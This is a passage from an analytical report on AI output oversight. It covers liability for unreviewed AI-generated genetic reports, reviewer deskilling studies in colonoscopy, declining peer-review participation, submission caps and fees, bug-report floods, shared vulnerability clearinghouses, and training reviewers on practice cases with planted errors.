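### Should whoever sets the volume carry the liability?

Naito argues that review becomes nominal when reviewers' workload stays above capacity and they remain accountable for the errors. It seems to follow that an organisation should be liable if it accepts more outputs than its reviewers can check. The genetics network would then be liable for errors in the 15 reports a week that nobody has time to read, even if it made a geneticist sign them.

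This works for Cigna and the hospital network because both can change the volume of work or the number of reviewers. It doesn't work for a court, which can't turn away filings when its judges are busy, or for volunteers who maintain free software. In those cases, the people who submit the work control whether anyone has checked it, so they should be accountable if no one has.

The organisation could also get round the rule by claiming that reviews take less time than they do. If the network declared that each report needed only 75 minutes, its 50 hours would appear to cover all 40. Someone independent would have to test the claim, for instance by planting errors in reports and comparing how many of them reviewers find in 75 minutes and in two hours. Computer records of how long each report was open would also help. The AI Act will require deployers to keep a system's logs for at least six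 months, but that minimum would be too short for a case like the girl's, whose wrong diagnosis took two years to discover.

A more serious objection is that an AI system may make fewer mistakes than people, in which case nominal oversight might do little harm. Naito replies that the number of serious failures matters more than the rate, and that failures will rise if volume grows faster than accuracy improves. If the network's volume doubled while the error rate fell from 5% to 3%, the number of faulty reports per week before review would rise from 2 to 2.4. But counting only failures ignores the rise in correct reports, from 38 to 77.6 per week.

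Even so, a system's accuracy doesn't justify signing a report as reviewed when the geneticist hasn't read it. If the network has good evidence that some reports are safe to use unread, it can publish that evidence and openly auto-accept those reports. Paying a geneticist to sign them unread doesn't make them safer, and it misleads the doctors who receive them.

Making the network liable shouldn't excuse the geneticist completely. A geneticist who had two hours for a report and spent ten minutes on it is at least partly at fault. The network should answer for reports that its reviewers had no time to check, and reviewers should answer for carelessness when they did have time. Missing an error after a competent two-hour review fits neither case, because reviewers who find 70% of errors will miss some however hard they try.

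### How liability changes what people do

Suppose one missed error in ten comes to light and leads to a $100,000 claim. A geneticist who reads five reports a week misses about four serious errors a year, and so would face a claim about every two and a half years even when working carefully. If the five geneticists also had to sign the 15 unread reports, each would face more than one claim a year.

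Personal liability would give reviewers a strong reason to refuse to sign AI reports they couldn't fully check. It might also lead them to order unnecessary tests, keep quiet about their own mistakes or stop reviewing AI reports. They couldn't remove the cause of the problem, since they can't hire anyone or reduce the number of patients.

The network, as the deployer, could be held liable. Its 58 or so missed errors a year would lead to about six claims, costing $585,000. Hiring enough geneticists to read the other 15 reports a week would cost $156,000 a year at $100 an hour, and would prevent about $273,000 in claims. But if only one error in 20 were discovered, the saving would be about $137,000, less than the extra reviews would cost. The network would also have a reason not to look for old errors, so holding the deployer liable works best when somebody else audits its reports.

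The developer has the most influence over the error rate. If it reduced the rate from 5% to 4%, the network would miss about 12 fewer errors a year, avoiding $117,000 in claims. Across 100 similar networks, the savings would be $11.7 million, which could pay for a lot of testing. A developer that caps its damages at $200, as Doctronic once did, has much less reason to spend the money. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and covers products first marketed from 9 December 2026, so developers there will find it harder to avoid paying for injuries that defects cause.

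Making the developer fully liable would go too far, because it would then pay for harm caused when hospitals skip reviews. It might also withdraw from small specialities, where a few sales can't cover the risk of one large claim. A better division would make the developer liable for defects it knew about or should have found, and the network liable for using the system without enough reviewers. An injured patient shouldn't have to work out the shares before receiving any money, so the patient could claim the full amount from the network, which could then recover part of it from the developer.

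Insurance would help ensure the money is there. It could also encourage checking before anyone is harmed, if the insurer charged less when a network read more of its reports or paid for random audits. Full cover at a flat price would discourage checking, since the network would save money by skipping reviews and the insurer would pay for the errors.

AI errors are hard to insure because one faulty update could produce the same mistake at 100 hospitals, and the claims would arrive together. A small field also has too few past claims for an insurer to estimate the risk well. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, so some organisations may have less cover than they assume.

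Christian Catalini, an economist who helped develop the model of automation and verification costs, wants liability rules that make firms pay for rare but severe harm. He also expects some AI companies to sell guaranteed results instead of software and take on the liability, according to MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026). Before setting a price, a company that guaranteed genetic reports would want to know how many hours of expert review each hospital had, and it could refuse to cover hospitals with too few.

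## Keeping enough qualified reviewers and limiting what they are sent

A hospital with too few reviewers can look for more or give the ones it has less to check. It can find more only if someone trained them years earlier.

### How people learn to review

Geneticists learn to judge difficult cases by working through many ordinary ones under supervision, and AI is taking over the ordinary cases. Catalini and colleagues call this problem the "missing junior loop". Each firm saves money by giving beginners' work to AI, and years later the whole field lacks people who can check what the AI produces. In their model, expertise changes each year by

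δ × E^γ × (P + σM)^(1−γ) − d × S.

S is the current stock of expertise, and d is the share of it that fades each year. E is time spent studying, P is practice on real work, and M is practice on simulated work. σ is the fidelity of the simulation, from 0 (useless) to 1 (as good as real work). γ measures how much the skill depends on theory, and δ is the speed of learning.

Because the formula multiplies study by practice, study alone produces no expertise. If study and practice matter equally (γ = 0.5) and firms cut practice by three quarters, expertise eventually falls to half its old level. If the skill is mostly practical (γ = 0.2), the same cut reduces expertise to a third. Simulated practice could fill the gap, but at a fidelity of 0.5 it takes two simulated hours to replace each lost hour, and trainees may have to pay for those hours instead of earning a wage.

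Catalini and colleagues did not estimate these quantities. They cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues on falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. This fits the first half of the argument, but nobody has yet shown the second half, that the field ends up with fewer or worse experts. That effect would take years to appear. Certification figures for clinical geneticists can't yet show whether it is happening, because those who qualified in 2025 did much of their training before AI could write a useful report.

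The genetics network could maintain its supply of qualified reviewers by having a trainee interpret five cases a week before seeing the AI's reports. If each case took an hour of a geneticist's supervision, the network would check two or three fewer reports a week, and the supervision would total 1,040 hours over four years. A newly qualified geneticist with ten review hours a week would make up those hours in two years, but only if they stayed. A hospital that expects its trainees to leave has little reason to provide this training, even though the field as a whole would benefit.

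### Whether experts lose skill when AI helps them

Experienced reviewers might also get worse at working without AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. The centres then used AI on some days but not others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

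The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

Something other than lost skill may explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% before it was introduced. The adjusted difference could be due to chance, but it is an odd result if the AI helped and the patients were similar. Three months is also a short time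 to lose a skill built up over an average of 27 years. If the effect is real, it seems more likely that the doctors were paying less attention on days without AI.

A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

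| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group's rate from before AI to after it. The trial is too small to rule out a moderate loss, since the experienced doctors' result is compatible with a fall to about 23%. Its Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Both results could be right if people become less attentive while they have AI and recover once it is gone. In that case, doctors at a hospital that keeps its AI would remain less attentive.

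The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but using the tool did not clearly teach them to do better without it. Most of their later improvement disappeared in the adjusted comparison.

*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that 53 doctors in Japan kept up their detection rate without AI over three years, and that those who started with high rates continued to improve. The experience they gained in that time could have hidden some loss of skill. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Spotting a polyp on a moving image is very different from weighing evidence about a gene. The genetics network could test its own staff by occasionally giving each geneticist a case without the AI's report and tracking the results.

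### How cheap papers could drive reviewers away

Reviewers who keep their skills may still stop volunteering. Peter Achim of the University of York models how this could happen at scientific journals in *The Verification Bottleneck*. His argument has five steps:

1. Researchers know how good their work is, but the editor sees only its scope, meaning how ambitious it looks. Ambitious papers used to be expensive to produce, which discouraged weaker researchers from imitating stronger ones.
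2. AI makes scope cheap. Suppose a weak researcher would gain $6,000 from the treatment that ambitious papers get, and producing one takes $8,000 of work. Imitation doesn't pay. If AI cuts the cost to $800, it does.
3. The editor can demand still more scope, which takes reviewers longer to check, or make imitation less rewarding. The second option means giving strong papers less scrutiny than they deserve and weak papers more.
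4. Either way, an hour of review now establishes less knowledge.
5. Reviewers give their time because they expect it to contribute something. They now expect less, so they give fewer hours, and the journal verifies even less.

The last step can make the loss noticeably larger. Suppose 10% more reviewer time would establish about 5% more knowledge, and the burden of an extra hour rises in proportion to the hours reviewers already give. If step 4 means that the same hours establish 10% less knowledge, reviewers withdraw about 7% of their time and the total loss of knowledge is about 13%.

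The decline does not happen if the editor can observe quality directly. The editor then doesn't have to infer quality from scope, so cheaper production does not reduce reviewer time or verified knowledge. A journal that received only proofs checked in Lean would be close to this case for correctness, but not for importance. The decline can also stop if the editor stops trying to distinguish between researchers and treats them all alike. Even where less knowledge is verified, society may benefit overall because research costs less to produce.

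Achim assumes that AI does nothing to make reviewing itself quicker, which is doubtful now that many reviewers use it. He doesn't estimate the size of the effect. A 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues, which Achim cites, gives some support to step 2. Among manuscripts written with AI help, more sophisticated writing went with a lower chance of publication, the reverse of the pattern in manuscripts people wrote alone. The model also doesn't fit the genetics network, where the reviewers are employees and nobody is disguising a weak case as a strong one.

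### Fewer reviewers accept invitations

Journals are finding it harder to recruit reviewers. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) summarises data from ScholarOne, a widely used system for submitting manuscripts. Reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024.

The number of reviews accepted was about flat or slightly up, even though the acceptance rate roughly halved, because invitations more than doubled over the period. For every 100 invitations that produced 43 acceptances at the start, there were at least 200 that produced 44 at the end. But the pool of reviewers grew by 54%, so the average reviewer accepted roughly a third fewer reviews, while publishers were receiving more papers.

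The fall is also weak evidence for Achim's explanation because much of it came before AI could write a plausible paper. Achim quotes figures from Fox and colleagues showing that, at six ecology and evolution journals, the share of invitations that led to a finished review dropped from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

Editors struggle to find reviewers partly because of whom they ask. Silverchair, which owns ScholarOne, says that editors rely most on the least effective search methods, and that people accept most often when they already have a relationship with the editor. For every 100 invitations, editors wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never reply. Reviewers in East and Southeast Asia accept more often than those in the United States and western Europe, so journals could probably recruit more people there with little effort. Wider recruitment won't help in a field so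 small that the editor already knows everyone who could review the paper.

### Limiting what arrives

Institutions can also reduce the amount of work that reaches reviewers. The main proposals save different kinds of work and shut out different people.

| Measure | What reviewers no longer have to read | Who may lose out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit per submitter | the excess from the heaviest submitters | prolific researchers, people who submit for a team |
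| Flat fee | outputs with little chance of success | people without funding |
| Cap on total load | anything beyond the available hours | people with long or urgent submissions |
| Required evidence | claims that fail a machine check | people who can't produce the evidence |
| No reward for reports | reports that people send only for money | independent researchers who live on rewards |

In 2026 arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month, according to Naito. Its computer science section had already stopped taking review and position papers that had not passed peer review elsewhere. The effect of a monthly limit depends on how many papers come from heavy users. If 90 people sent one paper a month each and ten sent 11 each, a limit of two would cut the total from 200 to 110, but if all 100 sent two each, the total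 would not change. The site must also be able to tell who is submitting, since a heavy user could otherwise post through colleagues or open more accounts. Naito gives no figures on the effect of arXiv's limit.

Fees are more common. In a census that Achim cites, 22.6% of 500 economics journals charged for submission, and the median fee among those was $143. If publication is worth $5,000 to an author, a $143 fee deters only papers with less than a 3% chance of acceptance. In Achim's model, a flat fee doesn't stop weak researchers who still submit from imitating strong ones, but charging more for more ambitious papers can. In the example above, the weak researcher gains $5,200 from imitation after paying for the AI, so the extra fee would have to exceed $5,200. A good researcher without a grant couldn't pay that. Journals could waive the fee for such researchers, but they would then need another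 way to tell who deserved it.

Naito proposes limiting the total work sent to reviewers instead of the number of submissions, because a patent application with 50 claims and 120 pages takes far longer to examine than one with three claims and ten pages. Under this scheme, Flow-by-Flow, software estimates the work from features it can count, and the institution admits submissions until the total reaches its reviewers' capacity. Any further submissions must be handled another way, such as through a waiting period tied to the submitter's identity.

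Suppose examiners need an hour for every ten pages and 12 minutes for every claim. The short application would count as 1.6 hours and the long one as 22. An office with 50 examiner hours a week could admit 31 short applications or two long ones. Applicants would have a reason to write more briefly, which is probably good, but also an undesirable incentive to split one invention across several applications.

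Because nobody judges content under this scheme, it uses no expert time and can't be fooled by polished writing, but it delays important submissions as readily as worthless ones. Naito replies that a right to submit is not a right to immediate processing. That is a fair answer for most patents, but not for a report of a software flaw that attackers are already using. The only evidence for the scheme is a simulation with assumed figures, in which work outgrew capacity a median of three years later than it did with improved review alone. In most runs, that advantage disappeared if the scheme's effect wore off within about six years.

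The genetics network could do without such a scheme by sequencing only 25 patients a week and checking every report, but the other 15 patients would then get no report.

Requiring evidence moves work from the reviewer to the person making the claim. A mathematician can supply a Lean proof, and someone reporting a software bug can supply a test that triggers it. How much time this saves reviewers depends on what is wrong with the submissions. Most of the reports in curl's November batch described real but trivial bugs, so requiring a working demonstration would have removed at most four of the 45. Requiring a demonstration that an attacker could do harm would filter out more, but some users who notice a dangerous fault wouldn't know how to produce one.

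Curl also permanently ended its paid bug bounties in January 2026 because it was receiving so many poor AI-generated reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Reports kept coming and their quality improved, but the improvement may have had little to do with ending payments, since security researchers gained access to better AI models in the spring. People and companies that want to test a model or build a reputation will send reports without payment. Ending rewards could also lead some independent researchers to stop looking for bugs in curl or sell what they find elsewhere.

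### Paying reviewers and sharing them

Paying reviewers can make them faster, but it may not attract more of them. Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor (2014) tested this on about 1,500 reviewers at the *Journal of Public Economics*. Reviewers offered $100 to finish within four weeks returned their reports sooner, and the quality didn't suffer, but the offer had little or no effect on how many people agreed to review. A shorter deadline without payment also made reviewers considerably faster. In a laboratory game modelled on peer review, Flaminio Squazzoni and colleagues (2013) found that material rewards made the reviewing worse.

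A larger fee might persuade more people to agree to review. Achim also considers a market in which researchers pay for the reviewer time they use. In the model, this removes the incentive to imitate, because anyone who submits an ambitious paper pays the full cost of checking it. Achim notes that paying by the hour or per report doesn't reward care. In a small field, higher pay may also only shift the same people's hours from other work to reviewing. If the genetics network paid its five doctors for another ten hours a week each, it could check every report, but those hours would probably come out of their clinic time.

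Sharing reviewers between networks helps if one network has time to spare. If a neighbouring network had 50 review hours and 20 reports a week, it could take five more. Two networks both at 160% of capacity would gain nothing, except perhaps a reviewer with different training. The European Union has run a version of this since 2017 through its European Reference Networks, which let a hospital consult specialists in other countries about a rare case while the patient's own doctor stays responsible for treatment. This shows that cross-border advice can work for single difficult cases, but reviewing routine reports every week would need a firm commitment of hours.

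Software companies and the US government are trying shared pools on a much larger scale. Infosecurity Magazine describes several that began in 2026:

- Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, has $5 billion and 20,000 engineers behind it. Customers send in a vulnerability, and Red Hat assesses it and writes a fix for the version they use.
- Athena, led by the company Chainguard, pools the flaws that its members find, patches them privately and then coordinates their disclosure to the original projects.
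- Akrites, from the Linux Foundation, aims to provide a shared team that fixes flaws in open-source software and a standard way to report them.
- Gold Eagle, a US government programme, is meant to lead to a national clearinghouse for vulnerabilities.

A clearinghouse could save a lot of work by merging duplicates before they reach a maintainer. Nearly a quarter of the entries in Anthropic's ledger were duplicates, and the share could be much higher when many companies run similar tools. But maintainers still have to decide whether a fix suits their project, and outside engineers will need time to learn the code. Athena's members also receive patched software before the flaws become public, so everyone else stays exposed for longer.

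The results so far are mostly announcements. Chainguard's chief executive said in early July, less than a month after Athena's launch, that it had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities. That is about six times as many as Project Glasswing's security firms had assessed by November, so "processed" almost certainly doesn't mean that a person had checked each one. It would be more useful to know how many fixes maintainers had accepted and how many hours each had taken them.

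### Practising on cases with known answers

Money can bring in more programmers fairly quickly, but not more clinical geneticists, who need years of training. Christian Catalini and colleagues think AI could speed up training by generating realistic practice cases. In MIT Sloan's summary of the work, Catalini suggests that a learner might compress years of experience into months. This is a hope rather than a finding, and a licensing board would want evidence before shortening anyone's training.

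Unlike real cases, practice cases let the trainee learn the right answer the same day. They can also contain far more errors. At a 5% error rate, a trainee who read five real reports a week would see about 13 serious errors a year, but could see that many in a fortnight of practice. Research on visual search provides some evidence that this helps. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback made people better at finding rare targets afterwards.

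The answers to practice cases need to come from a source other than the AI. If the same model writes the reports and the practice cases, trainees may learn its mistakes as facts. It would be safer to start with old cases that a family study or a laboratory test has settled, then use AI to vary the details and plant errors of known kinds.

Qualified reviewers could also check practice reports, each with a planted error. If each of the five geneticists checked one a month, the network would give up about five real reviews a month and have 60 results after a year. If the geneticists had found 42 of the errors, the network could estimate that they catch between about 58% and 80% of errors like the planted ones. It could also see which kinds they kept missing.
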